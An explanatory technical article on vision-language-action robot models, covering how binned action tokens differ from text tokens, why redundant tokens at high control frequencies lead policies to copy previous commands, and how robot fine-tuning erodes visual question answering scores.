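# Distribution shift between language-model tokens and robot actions

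## How a language model becomes a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs motor commands for a robot. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model (VLM), which was trained on web-scale images and text to answer in text, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) named the category. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any system that generates actions from images and language and is built on at least one large pretrained model, including systems where a language model writes a plan and separate software moves the arm. In the narrower kind, the pretrained network (the backbone) must produce the motor commands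 itself, and almost nothing in its earlier training resembles them. That mismatch is the distribution shift between language-model tokens and robot actions.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, symbols from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens of thousands of entries. Most tokenizers build the vocabulary by merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word takes one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss:

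$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the actual next token and $c$ is whatever else the model receives, such as an image. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum (in natural logarithms). If it gave 256 candidates equal probability, the token adds about 5.5. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The loss depends only on the probability of the right token, so giving probability to a nearly right token doesn't reduce it. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats, which is called autoregressive decoding.

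In most recent VLMs, a visual encoder divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector then maps these vectors into the space where the language model represents its tokens, and the language model processes patches and words as one sequence. OpenVLA, an open robot model that appears often in this literature, has two encoders, one that captures meaning well and one that captures spatial detail well. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how each encoder produces 256 patch vectors per image. The joined vectors go into Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

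So a language model can take in continuous vectors without much trouble, but it can only output probabilities over a finite list of symbols.

### What a robot action is

An action is a short list of real numbers that the robot receives at a fixed rate. In one common convention, three numbers give the change in position of the end-effector (the hand at the end of the arm), three give its change in rotation, and one is for the gripper. In another, the numbers are target positions for the joints. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao et al., 2023) uses joint targets for a pair of six-joint arms with grippers, so each action has 14 numbers. A simple controller inside the motors then drives each joint to its target. Other systems command joint torques or hand velocities, and a mobile robot needs extra numbers for its base.

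The control frequency is the number of actions per second. Some recorded datasets run at 5 Hz, while Zhao and colleagues recorded and controlled their robot arms at 50 Hz for tasks such as slotting in a battery, where an error of millimetres means failure.

At such rates, running a large network for every command makes little sense, so many policies instead predict an action chunk, a sequence of $H$ future actions $a_{1:H}$ from one observation. Zhao and colleagues introduced chunking to robot learning for other reasons. Predicting $k$ steps at once cuts the number of separate decisions by a factor of $k$, so errors have fewer chances to compound. It also helps with pauses in human demonstrations, which a policy that outputs one step at a time handles badly because the right moment to resume depends on how long the pause has lasted. The drawback is a long output. One second of motion takes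 35 numbers for a single arm at 5 Hz and 700 for two arms at 50 Hz.

Robots learn these actions mostly from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while the system records the images and commands. Training then fits a policy, a mapping from observations to actions, to the recordings. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2022) describes the standard method, behavioural cloning, which minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions given the images and the instruction. When the actions are tokens, this is the cross-entropy loss above. The simplest way to turn actions into tokens is binning, which divides the range of each number in a command into equal intervals and gives each interval a token. A motor command then becomes a short string of tokens, and the training code for language models runs on it with few changes.

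Four datasets and test beds come up again and again:

- **BridgeV2** is a collection of real household manipulation recordings from a single arm, with seven numbers per action at 5 Hz.
- **DROID** is a large collection of real recordings from many different places, also with seven numbers per action but at 15 Hz.
- **LIBERO** is a simulated benchmark of more than 130 tasks with language instructions. Researchers usually report success rates on four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.
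- **SimplerEnv** reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation, so that researchers can test a policy trained on real recordings without owning the robot. Its BridgeV2 version has four tasks, such as putting an eggplant in a basket.

The real-robot scores come from far fewer trials than the simulated ones. In *π0* (2024), Black, Brown and colleagues typically ran ten trials per task and method, so one lucky grasp can change a success rate by ten percentage points.

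### Why start from a language model at all

The main reason to start from a pretrained language model is that it has knowledge robot data could not supply. *Speaking robot*, Google's blog post about RT-2, gives the example of a bag of crisps, which becomes rubbish once somebody has eaten the crisps. A model trained on the web has learned this without any robot demonstration. Brohan and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining over about 6,000 trials. On tasks from the robot data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, its predecessor without a pretrained language-model backbone. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. When they trained the same architecture from scratch at 5 billion parameters, it did very poorly, so they did not try training the 55-billion-parameter version from scratch.

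They also found that web pretraining gave the robot no new motions. It could move an object to a picture of a heart, an instruction absent from its robot data, but only by using the reaching and placing motions it had learned from demonstrations. Web pretraining contributed knowledge of what to act on. Robot training must add movement skills while preserving that knowledge, so it can do harm as well as good.

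Later evidence for the benefit is confounded by model size. Black and colleagues found that π0 followed instructions much better than a version without VLM pretraining, but π0 was also seven times larger. They acknowledge the confound and explain that a large model is hard to train on their data without pretraining.

The other, practical attraction is that next-token prediction already works at billions of parameters and has mature software and hardware. *OpenVLA* (2024) lists this among the main advantages of the approach, along with the prospect that robotics will benefit from each improvement in VLMs.

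RT-1 (2022) was a 35-million-parameter network that Google trained on about 130,000 demonstrations, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. It already output binned actions, at 3 Hz, but it had no pretrained language model as its backbone. RT-2 (2023) kept the binned actions and used VLMs of up to 55 billion parameters as the backbone, trained on robot and web data together; the largest ran at 1 to 3 Hz. OpenVLA (2024) was an openly released model of the same kind, with 7 billion parameters and 970,000 training demonstrations. It beat a 55-billion-parameter successor of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. The company Physical Intelligence dropped discrete outputs in π0 (2024). It attached an action expert, a smaller network that produces continuous actions, to a 3-billion-parameter VLM, trained the combined model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and used it to control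 robots at up to 50 Hz. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) classes RT-2 and OpenVLA as the first generation and π0 as the start of the second. In a review of common designs, *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) still lists both continuous and discrete outputs, on backbones mostly of 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### How motor commands differ from text

Text is already made of discrete symbols, but motor commands are continuous. To represent them with a finite vocabulary, engineers have to convert them into discrete tokens, which reduces precision or lengthens the sequence.

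Actions also have a natural distance between them, which words lack. Moving a hand 41 millimetres is nearly the same as moving it 42, and quite different from moving it 5. A language model learns from usage which words are alike, but its loss does not depend on how close a wrong token is to the right one. Suppose the right action falls in interval 128. A model that puts nearly all its probability on interval 129 gets the same loss as one that puts it on interval 5, provided both assign the same probability to 128. On the robot, the first error may be harmless and the second may knock over a glass.

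Robot data is also much scarcer than the data used to pretrain language models. *OpenVLA* estimates that its model's components probably saw trillions of tokens of web data in pretraining. Open X-Embodiment, a community effort that pooled more than 70 robot datasets, held a little over two million trajectories at the time. Language models typically go through their data once or twice. OpenVLA, a network whose value lies in its breadth, went through its narrow robot data 27 times, because performance on the real robot kept improving until the model predicted more than 95% of its training action tokens correctly.

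### Two kinds of shift

People use "distribution shift" for several things in robotics, and two of them concern tokens.

The statistical shift is a difference in how predictable each token is from the ones before it. In ordinary text, the next token usually adds some information. A robot arm moves smoothly, so the next command is often almost a copy of the last. A joint turning at 10 degrees per second moves 2 degrees between commands at 5 Hz but only 0.2 degrees at 50 Hz. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learning signal in next-token prediction is proportional to the information each token adds to the ones before it. When each number in a command gets its own token, that information goes to zero as the control frequency rises, even though the motion is no simpler.

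The representational shift is a difference in how the pretrained model already treats the symbols. The model has learned a vector for every token in its vocabulary, along with the contexts where that token is likely to appear. If an engineer assigns a rarely used token the meaning "two centimetres to the left", the model has to learn that meaning from scratch. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-3-12B, an open VLM, before any robot training and found that it gave much higher probability to actions written in words than to actions written in its least likely tokens. They argue that this gap forces heavier retraining and so contributes to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) starts from the observation that robot fine-tuning still makes VLAs largely lose their skills with images and language.

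A method can address one of the two shifts without addressing the other. The tokenizer of Pertsch and colleagues compresses motion so that each token carries more information, then writes the result in the least used tokens of the vocabulary. This addresses the statistical shift but leaves the representational shift about the same. Spelling out 50 commands per second in plain English would address the representational shift instead.

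Both are distinct from the differences between robots and datasets that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) mostly mean by the term in *Bridging Scale Discrepancies in Robotic Control via Language-Based Action Representations*. They are also distinct from the shift best known in imitation learning, which concerns the states a robot gets into. A policy trained on demonstrations learns what to do in the states the expert visited. After one mistake it may reach a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow, and so it errs again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, where independent errors would give $T\epsilon$. For an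 error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert label the states it reaches. It does not address how actions are written down.

Predicting actions in chunks reduces the drift into unfamiliar states, because the policy makes fewer separate decisions. But when a model generates a chunk token by token, each command is part of the context for the next one, so the model can easily lower its training loss by copying the previous command.

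## One token per number, and why it fails on fast, smooth motion

How easily a model can rely on that copying depends on how engineers encode the commands. Binning, the oldest scheme in VLAs and still a common one, makes it very easy. As Lian, Yu and colleagues note in *ActionPiece* (2026), binning represents every coordinate and every time step separately. It worked well enough to get the field started on robots that take a few commands per second, but it can fail completely on robots that take 20 or 50.

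### From a motor command to a token

The engineer first fixes a range for each number in a command, such as how far the hand should move sideways in the next step. In RT-1, Brohan and colleagues divided the range between each variable's lower and upper bounds into 256 equal bins, and RT-2 used the same scheme. *OpenVLA* kept the 256 bins but set the ends of the range at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. Values outside the range go into the first or last bin.

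For a range from $l$ to $h$ with $N$ bins, the bin width $\Delta$, the bin index $k$ of a value $a$, and the value $\hat a$ that the robot finally receives are:

$$\Delta = \frac{h-l}{N}, \qquad k = \min\left(N-1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{\mathrm{clip}(a,l,h)-l}{\Delta} \right\rfloor\right), \qquad \hat a = l + \left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta$$

The clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end. Decoding returns the middle of the bin, so for values inside the range the rounding error is at most $\Delta/2$.

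Suppose the range runs from −40 to 40 millimetres per step. Each bin is then 0.31 mm wide, and the rounding error is at most 0.16 mm. A command of 12.3 mm falls in bin 167, and the robot receives 12.34 mm.

OpenVLA's developers set the range by percentiles because a few outliers can stretch a range that covers all the data. If the data contain stray jumps of 400 mm in each direction, covering them makes every bin ten times as wide, raises the maximum error to 1.6 mm, and leaves most bins nearly empty. But the percentile method clips about 2% of the values in each dimension by construction, and some of those are real movements. For example, clipping cuts a deliberate 60 mm movement to just under 40 mm.

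Each bin index then needs a token. Brohan and colleagues built versions of RT-2 on two backbones, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so they used the token for "128" to represent bin 128. PaLM-E does not, so they overwrote the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary. OpenVLA's developers did the same, because the Llama tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens. In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) argue that repurposing entries like this damages the backbone's understanding of language.

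Training is then ordinary next-token prediction. OpenVLA computes the cross-entropy loss on the action tokens only. During robot tasks, the software lets RT-2 sample only valid action tokens, so it can't produce a word in the middle of a movement.

A full RT-2 action consists of eight integers: the usual seven for the hand and gripper, plus a flag for ending the episode. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) used the same eight dimensions, with 256 bins each, for the successors of RT-1 and RT-2 that it trained on data from many robots. RT-2 and OpenVLA both output one such action at a time. For an action chunk of $H$ steps with $D$ numbers each, the token count is

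$$n = H \times D$$

so one second of motion from a seven-number arm at 20 Hz takes 140 tokens. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) still used this layout, with seven tokens per time step, on a language model that generates text by diffusion. Sequences of this length are also slow to generate.

### How fine 256 bins are

The rounding error can be much larger than 0.16 mm when a command gives a joint's target angle. If the joint can turn through 180 degrees, each bin covers 0.70 degrees and the error can reach 0.35 degrees. For a shoulder joint with the hand 60 centimetres away, that moves the hand by 3.7 mm, which is too much for a task like slotting in a battery.

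Rounding also distorts small differences between demonstrations. Lian and colleagues point out that if two actions have rounding errors $e_i$ and $e_j$, the difference between them changes by $e_j - e_i$. Two joint targets half a degree apart may come out identical or 0.70 degrees apart. If the demonstrator used that half degree to adjust to a slightly different object position, the policy can't recover the adjustment, even if it predicts every token correctly.

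More bins reduce these errors, but in a shared vocabulary each new bin takes an entry away from text. Goyal and colleagues argue that fine control can require thousands of bins, though their own results suggest that using only a few hundred reduces success modestly, at least in simulation. Their model, VLA-0, writes each number as an integer in text, so its resolution can change without changing the vocabulary. On LIBERO, it succeeded 94.7% of the time with a resolution of 1,000, 93.2% with 250 and 94.2% with 4,000. Coarse rounding is therefore unlikely to explain a policy that makes no progress at all.

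### Room for two good actions

Discrete outputs have an advantage over the simplest continuous ones. Suppose a cup stands between the hand and its target. In half the demonstrations the person steers 30 mm to the left, and in the other half 30 mm to the right. A network that predicts a single number and minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, which is zero, so the hand runs into the cup. A categorical output assigns a probability to every bin, so it can put half the probability on bin 32 and half on bin 224. Sampling then picks one side or the other. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) lists this among the immediate benefits of treating actions as tokens.

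RT-1 provides the best-known evidence. Brohan and colleagues replaced its bins with a continuous output in the form of a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, without changing the rest of the model. Success fell from 97% to 68% on familiar tasks, from 76% to 43% on unfamiliar tasks, and from 83% to 37% with distracting objects on the table. They attributed the drop to the single peak. The drop is large, but a Gaussian is a weak kind of continuous output. Diffusion and flow matching, like bins, can represent several distinct actions, so the result does not count against them.

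Bins alone do not solve the whole problem, because the numbers in a command also have to fit together. Suppose the left route around the cup goes up and the right route goes down. A model that picks each number independently can combine left with down. Autoregressive decoding avoids this in principle, because the model picks the vertical movement based on the side it has already picked. But when Brohan and colleagues added it to RT-1, success on familiar tasks fell to 85% and the time per prediction rose from 15 to 36 milliseconds, so they left it out. RT-2 and OpenVLA brought it back because their backbones generate text that way.

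### Near misses and wild misses

The categorical output can assign probability to two distant actions at once because the loss treats the bins as unrelated classes. For the same reason, the loss does not depend on how far a wrong bin is from the right one.

The gradient shows this directly. Let $z_j$ be the score that the network gives bin $j$ before it turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$. If the recorded action falls in bin $k$, then

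$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=k]$$

where the last term is 1 for the right bin and 0 for all the others. Training lowers the score of each wrong bin in proportion to its probability, and distance from $k$ appears nowhere. Under squared error, a miss of 100 bins costs ten thousand times as much as a miss of one. The problem is not specific to robots: *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025) reports it for models that predict, as numerical scores, how people perceive images.

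A model can still learn that neighbouring bins are alike, because near-identical scenes in the data lead to slightly different commands. But it has to learn this from examples, and robot examples are scarce. *MolmoAct* (2025) gives its robot model a small initial advantage by assigning adjacent bins adjacent symbols from the end of the vocabulary. Many of these symbols share characters, so neighbouring bins start training with more similar representations, though the loss is unchanged.

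Soft labels spread the training target's probability over neighbouring bins instead of putting it all on one. In the earlier example, 12.3 mm lies between the centres of bins 166 and 167, at 12.03 and 12.34 mm. A target with 14% on the first and 86% on the second has an average of 12.3 mm. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) does this in two dimensions, for longitudinal and lateral acceleration, with weights on the four surrounding grid points. It shows that this removes the rounding error inside a grid cell if the model reproduces the target distribution exactly. In the cup example, though, averaging over all the bins would again steer the hand into the cup, so this decoding is safe only when the probability is concentrated around one value.

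The indifference to distance also makes training figures hard to interpret, because token accuracy counts only exact matches. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) compared a fine-tuned OpenVLA with the original on held-out BridgeV2 recordings and found that the fine-tuned model had slightly lower exact accuracy, but markedly more of its predictions were within five bins of the recorded value. With bins of 0.31 mm, five bins is about 1.6 mm. For reaching towards a carrot, the share within five bins probably matters more than exact accuracy, but neither measures whether the robot completed the task.

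*E0* (2025) defends the plain version, arguing that treating bins as unrelated makes a policy precise, whereas regression penalises a close prediction only slightly and so tolerates smoothed-out actions. It also cites Tang and Agrawal (2020), who argue on theoretical grounds that independent bins can express arbitrarily complex distributions that a Gaussian can't. Their argument is sound and fits the RT-1 result, and the argument about precision may well hold when data are plentiful. But *E0* also credits the separation of bins for binned models' leading results in fine-grained control, which is hard to reconcile with the results researchers got when they applied binning to fast robots.

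### Less information per token as control gets faster

A joint with a 180-degree range, divided into 256 bins, passes through 128 bins per second if it crosses the range in two seconds at a steady speed. The table gives the change between consecutive commands at several control frequencies. The last column is for a joint that speeds up from rest to that same speed in half a second. It gives the error, ignoring rounding, from predicting that each change will equal the last one.

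| Control frequency | Turn per command | Bins per command | Error of assuming the same change again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 18° | 25.6 | 10.2 bins |
| 20 Hz | 4.5° | 6.4 | 0.64 bins |
| 50 Hz | 1.8° | 2.56 | 0.10 bins |
| 500 Hz | 0.18° | 0.256 | 0.001 bins |

At 500 Hz the joint stays in the same bin for about four commands in a row, so roughly three tokens in four repeat the previous one. A predictor that assigns probability 0.744 to the same bin and 0.256 to the next one has an average loss of 0.57 per token, compared with 5.5 for a uniform guess over 256 bins. It doesn't use the camera image, only the previous token and the direction the joint is turning.

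At 50 Hz, copying the previous command is usually wrong by two or three bins, but extending the last movement in a straight line is almost always right to within rounding. At 20 Hz, this extrapolation is still off by less than a bin. At 5 Hz, it is off by ten bins whenever the joint speeds up or slows down, so a model needs other information to predict the next command. The extrapolation error grows with the square of the time step, while the change per command grows only in proportion to it.

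Commands that give a change in position have a similar problem. At a steady speed, each command is identical to the one before, even at 5 Hz. If the range covers full speed in both directions, consecutive commands differ by 51 bins at 5 Hz, 5 bins at 50 Hz and half a bin at 500 Hz while the joint in the last column speeds up.

Information theory gives the general form. Write $S$ for entropy, the average uncertainty about something, and $o$ for the observation. The entropy of a whole chunk of tokens is the sum of what each token adds:

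$$S(T_1,\dots,T_n \mid o) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(T_i \mid T_1,\dots,T_{i-1},o)$$

This sum is also the lowest average total loss any model can reach. The left side depends mostly on the motion. A smooth reach towards a cup takes only a few numbers to describe, and recording it ten times as often barely increases how many are needed. But it multiplies the number of terms on the right by ten, so the average term has to shrink. Pertsch and colleagues call the information each token adds "marginal information".

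Tokens that are easy to predict make a task harder to learn, partly because every term in the gradient formula above is near zero for a token that the model already predicts confidently. A few tokens depend on the scene, such as those at the start of the chunk and those where the hand slows down to grasp, but their share of the average loss shrinks as the chunk fills up with predictable ones. A model that ignores the camera can already have a low loss, and further training improves it only slowly.

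The other reason is that the model's context differs between training and use on the robot. In training, the model predicts each token from the recorded commands. A model that always copies the last command is never far off, because its context keeps updating with the recorded motion. On the robot, the context consists of the model's own outputs, so if it copies the first command and then keeps copying the copy, the arm never moves. Always picking the most probable token makes this worse. If a model predicted from only the latest token at 500 Hz, a repeat would in fact be the most probable next token at every step, so the model would never leave the first bin.

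Real recordings also contain pauses, which make policies even more likely to stand still. In some of the demonstrations that Pertsch and colleagues used for two-armed robots, the arms hovered in place at the start. For those tasks, the team usually had to sample with a little randomness to get the policies to leave the home position.

Bins can still represent fast motion. The equation above holds at any frequency, and a model with enough training could in principle learn every term. Pertsch and colleagues describe the effect as much slower convergence. The argument also applies only when a model outputs several time steps in one sequence. In a single RT-2 or OpenVLA action, the seven or eight tokens describe different dimensions at the same moment, so the sequence contains no earlier value of the same dimension to copy. In a binned chunk for two arms, the previous value of the same dimension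 is 14 tokens back.

*OpenVLA* lists its inability to reach 50 Hz control as a limitation and suggests action chunking as a possible solution. But with binning, chunking doesn't change the number of tokens per second, and it introduces the redundancy that single-step policies avoid.

### The same curves at different sampling rates

To test the argument without robots, Pertsch and colleagues built a small artificial task in which a model predicts the smooth curve (a cubic spline) through four random points. The points stand in for the camera image, since they contain all the information the model needs, and the curve stands in for the action chunk. The researchers assigned each value on the curve to one of 256 bins and trained a small autoregressive transformer to predict the resulting tokens one after another.

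They then changed only the sampling rate of the curves, from 25 steps per sequence to 800. At low rates, the model's predictions stayed close to the true curve. As the rate went up, the error rose steeply, until the model just repeated the first value. The curves were no more complex at 800 steps than at 25, so the difficulty came from how the tokens represented them.

The copying argument predicts a flat line. A model with too little capacity or training might have failed in many other ways, such as by producing a jagged curve or a smooth curve through the wrong points.

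Going from 25 to 800 steps makes neighbouring tokens more alike, but it also makes the sequence 32 times as long, and long sequences are harder for small models anyway. This experiment alone therefore can't separate the effects of redundancy and length. In their robot experiments, they transformed the motion so that most of the information sat in a few tokens but left the sequence at its full length. The resulting policies did better than binned ones, but not as well as policies with short sequences, so redundancy and length both seem to matter.

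### Evidence from robots

Pertsch and colleagues then trained robot policies on one-second chunks. Most used the π0 model with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, but with discrete tokens instead of its continuous outputs. In table bussing, a single arm at 20 Hz has to sort twelve objects into a rubbish bin and a dish container. Some utensils lie on top of rubbish, and some objects block others. In shirt folding, two arms at 50 Hz fold T-shirts that start flat on the table. The binned policies could not make progress on either task.

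Both tasks are hard for reasons other than speed, so the failures alone are weak evidence against binned tokens. But the policies did learn when the researchers compressed the same recordings into fewer tokens, using either of two quite different methods. Compressed tokens also did much better than OpenVLA's own bins at shirt folding, in a version of OpenVLA modified to take several camera images and predict one-second chunks. The data and the backbone were evidently good enough, so the binned tokens probably caused the failures.

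Binning the robot's joint positions as an input caused no comparable trouble. Pertsch and colleagues used 256 bins for this in all their policies and found it sufficient. The model doesn't have to predict these tokens, so it doesn't matter how much new information each one adds to the one before.

They also cite OpenVLA's experience with DROID, the 15 Hz dataset, as an earlier sign of the same problem, but this evidence is weaker. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID a weight of 10% in the training mixture, saw that token accuracy on it remained low throughout, and dropped it for the last third of training. They suspected that DROID was too diverse for the model or for that weight. Their explanation seems to fit better, because OpenVLA predicts one action at a time from a single image and so has no earlier commands to copy. Redundancy should also make tokens easy to predict, which would show up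 as high accuracy.

OpenVLA also worked at 15 Hz after fine-tuning. It was fine-tuned on 10 to 150 demonstrations per task for two robot set-ups, one running at 5 Hz and the other at 15 Hz, and was the only method tested that reached at least 50% success on every task. Diffusion Policy, a continuous method that predicts chunks of actions, still produced smoother and more precise motion on narrow, dexterous tasks.

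Later tests of binned chunks gave poor results, but not total failure. In *OAT*, Liu, Han and colleagues trained policies with the same architecture on several action formats in four simulated benchmarks. Each chunk covered 32 steps, or 224 binned tokens on LIBERO.

| Success rate | LIBERO | RoboMimic | MetaWorld | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bins | 14.4% | 39.5% | 14.5% | 27.7% |
| FAST | 23.0% | 24.0% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
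| Diffusion | 36.6% | 67.1% | 19.3% | 54.0% |

Binning did worse than diffusion in every test, but it did better than FAST, the compression method of Pertsch and colleagues, on three of the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute FAST's low scores to token sequences that do not decode into valid actions. On a real arm, their binned policy placed a ball in a cup in 4 of 20 trials and stacked cups in 8 of 20, compared with 14 and 11 for diffusion. They attribute the binned policy's lower success rates mainly to the delay from generating so many tokens. This delay is a different problem from copying, and we can't tell from success rates alone which of the two caused the failures.

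VLA-0 is the strongest evidence that one token per number does not always fail at high frequency. It writes one integer for every dimension at every time step, which is as redundant as binning, yet it reached 94.7% on LIBERO without large-scale robot pretraining. According to Lian and colleagues, the LIBERO data run at 20 Hz, the same rate as table bussing.

Goyal and colleagues tried to prevent copying by hiding random characters in the target string during training, so that the model could not rely on continuing a sequence of numbers it had already started and had to use the image and the instruction. Without this masking, success fell from 94.7% to 93.5%, so the shortcut did some harm, but the model mostly learned the task anyway. VLA-0 also differs from binned policies in writing its numbers as familiar text, and LIBERO is a simulation with far less demanding movements than folding a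 shirt. The frequency at which binning breaks down probably depends on the task, the chunk length and the amount of training, and none of these experiments varied all three.

### Why text suffers less from this

Text is redundant too. After the letters "informatio", the next letter is almost certainly "n", and a model that predicted English one letter at a time would make many predictions this easy. Language models mostly avoid this because their tokenizers first merge common sequences, often by byte-pair encoding, so "information" may become one token. Merging removes much of the predictability, so the next token is harder to guess than the next letter. Copying the previous token also works poorly in text, because the same word rarely occurs twice in a row.

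A sentence has a fixed number of words, which also limits how redundant text can be. Motor commands have no such limit because the same motion can be recorded at ten times the sampling rate.

Byte-pair encoding applied directly to the binned tokens would miss most of the repetition. A joint that moves 2.56 bins per command might produce the tokens 17, 19, 22, 24. The same movement from another starting position gives 117, 119, 122, 124, and the two sequences have no token in common. In a chunk, the tokens for each joint are also separated by those of the other joints. The repetition is in the shape of the movement, so a tokenizer has to capture that shape before it looks for common patterns. FAST does this by representing each chunk as a sum of cosine waves.

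## How far action tokens lie from text, and what training on them does

Action tokens remain unfamiliar to the backbone whether they are produced by binning or compression. Several researchers blame this unfamiliarity for the loss of image and language skills that often follows robot training. The loss is severe on the usual tests, but most of the evidence points to causes other than the tokens.

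### Measuring the distance

Hancock and colleagues measured the gap in log-probability between two formats for writing robot actions, using Gemma-3-12B before any robot training. The first format uses ordinary decimal numbers, so −0.023 is a movement of 23 millimetres. The second, in the version they later trained, keeps the minus signs and decimal points but replaces each digit with one of the ten tokens Gemma is least likely to output, which are unused placeholders in its vocabulary of about 262,000 entries.

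The plain numbers were bound to get the higher probability, because the researchers chose the placeholders for being improbable. The gap also overstates how much the model has to learn. Spreading probability evenly over 262,000 entries would give a loss of 12.5 per token, so Gemma's least likely tokens must start above that. But once the model has learned that the same ten placeholders always appear where a digit belongs, it can guess evenly among them, and the loss falls to 2.3 without any knowledge of robots. Learning which digit each placeholder stands for takes longer. Gemma has already learned from text to treat 7 as close to 8, and 0.02 as much smaller than 0.2, but it has to learn such relations between the placeholders from robot data.

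Early training could still do harm. Training makes larger corrections to the network when the right token is less probable, so in the first batches the placeholders cause larger corrections than ordinary digits usually do. That would fit Hancock and colleagues' argument about heavier retraining, but their measurement doesn't establish that these corrections damage anything.

A token that is probable in text can also have an unfamiliar meaning as an action. In one version of RT-2, the common number "128" came to mean that the robot's hand should hardly move.

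In their work on scale discrepancies between robots, Zhang and colleagues added 256 action tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, a language model, and trained it on robot data. To see where these tokens lay after training, they reduced the token vectors to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. In models trained to output only action tokens, these tokens lay well away from the original vocabulary. The gap was smaller when the model first had to write a short description of the movement, such as "move forward left".

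The plots cover one training set from LIBERO's Spatial suite and give no numerical distances. New tokens also have no pretraining, so part of the separation may reflect their vectors' initial values. Distance is also not necessarily harmful. The largest pretrained model succeeded 78.1% of the time on LIBERO with the written descriptions and 71.2% without them, but a description also gives the model a rough plan, which could help regardless of any effect on the vectors.

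### Question answering after robot training

The damage that training on action tokens does to a VLM is easier to measure than the tokens' distance from text. Hancock and colleagues tested several VLAs and Prismatic, the VLM from which OpenVLA was built, on twelve standard visual question answering benchmarks. The table gives scores for six of them, in per cent. MMMU, MMStar and AI2D are mostly multiple choice, TextVQA and DocVQA require reading text in photographs and documents, and RealWorldQA is about everyday scenes.

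| Model | MMMU | MMStar | AI2D | TextVQA | DocVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 35.0 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 30.8 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ECoT | 26.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.6 |
| MolmoAct | 28.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 8.6 |
| π0.5 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve tests. ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it acts, did about as badly. MolmoAct and π0.5, a successor to π0, were co-trained, meaning that their robot training also included image-and-text data. MolmoAct kept much of its ability to read, but π0.5 did poorly on most tests. Both models normally take images from several cameras, and the tests supplied only one, which may have lowered their scores.

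Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, found a similar collapse in newer backbones. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B on robot data and tracked the models' scores on four tests. On one of these, POPE, in which the model must say whether a given object appears in an image, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. When they mixed general visual questions into the robot data at a ratio of one to one, the scores still dropped steeply as training went on.

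### What a score of zero measures

A score near zero is worse than guessing. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 50%, and guessing on MMStar or AI2D would score about 25%. Scores this low mean the model hardly ever gave an answer that the scoring software could recognise.

MolmoAct scored 58.7% on reading documents but only 2.0% on multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. A model that can read a page can presumably make out a labelled diagram, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. OpenVLA's 26.3% on MMMU is not evidence that it retained knowledge, because MMMU's standard scoring code picks an option at random when it finds no answer in the reply. A model that produced only motor commands would get about the same score.

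OpenVLA might well output only action tokens, even when asked a question about an image. The correct output in its robot training was always a string of action tokens, so the model could lower its loss by raising the scores of those tokens regardless of the input. That change alone would stop it from answering visual questions, even if the rest of the network were intact. A simple check would be to block action tokens when the model is asked a question, the reverse of RT-2's restriction to them, and see whether it can still answer.

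ECoT's score is harder to explain because the model writes English before every action, so it can't have stopped producing words. But its sentences follow a fixed pattern of plans and movements, and a model that answers a question about a chart with a plan for moving its gripper also scores zero. OpenVLA scored 43.0% on the Chinese version of the MMBench test and zero on the English version. Its robot instructions were in English, so English questions may have triggered action tokens where Chinese ones did not, though a quirk in the scoring could also explain the gap. Either way, the English zero is poor evidence that the model had lost its visual knowledge.

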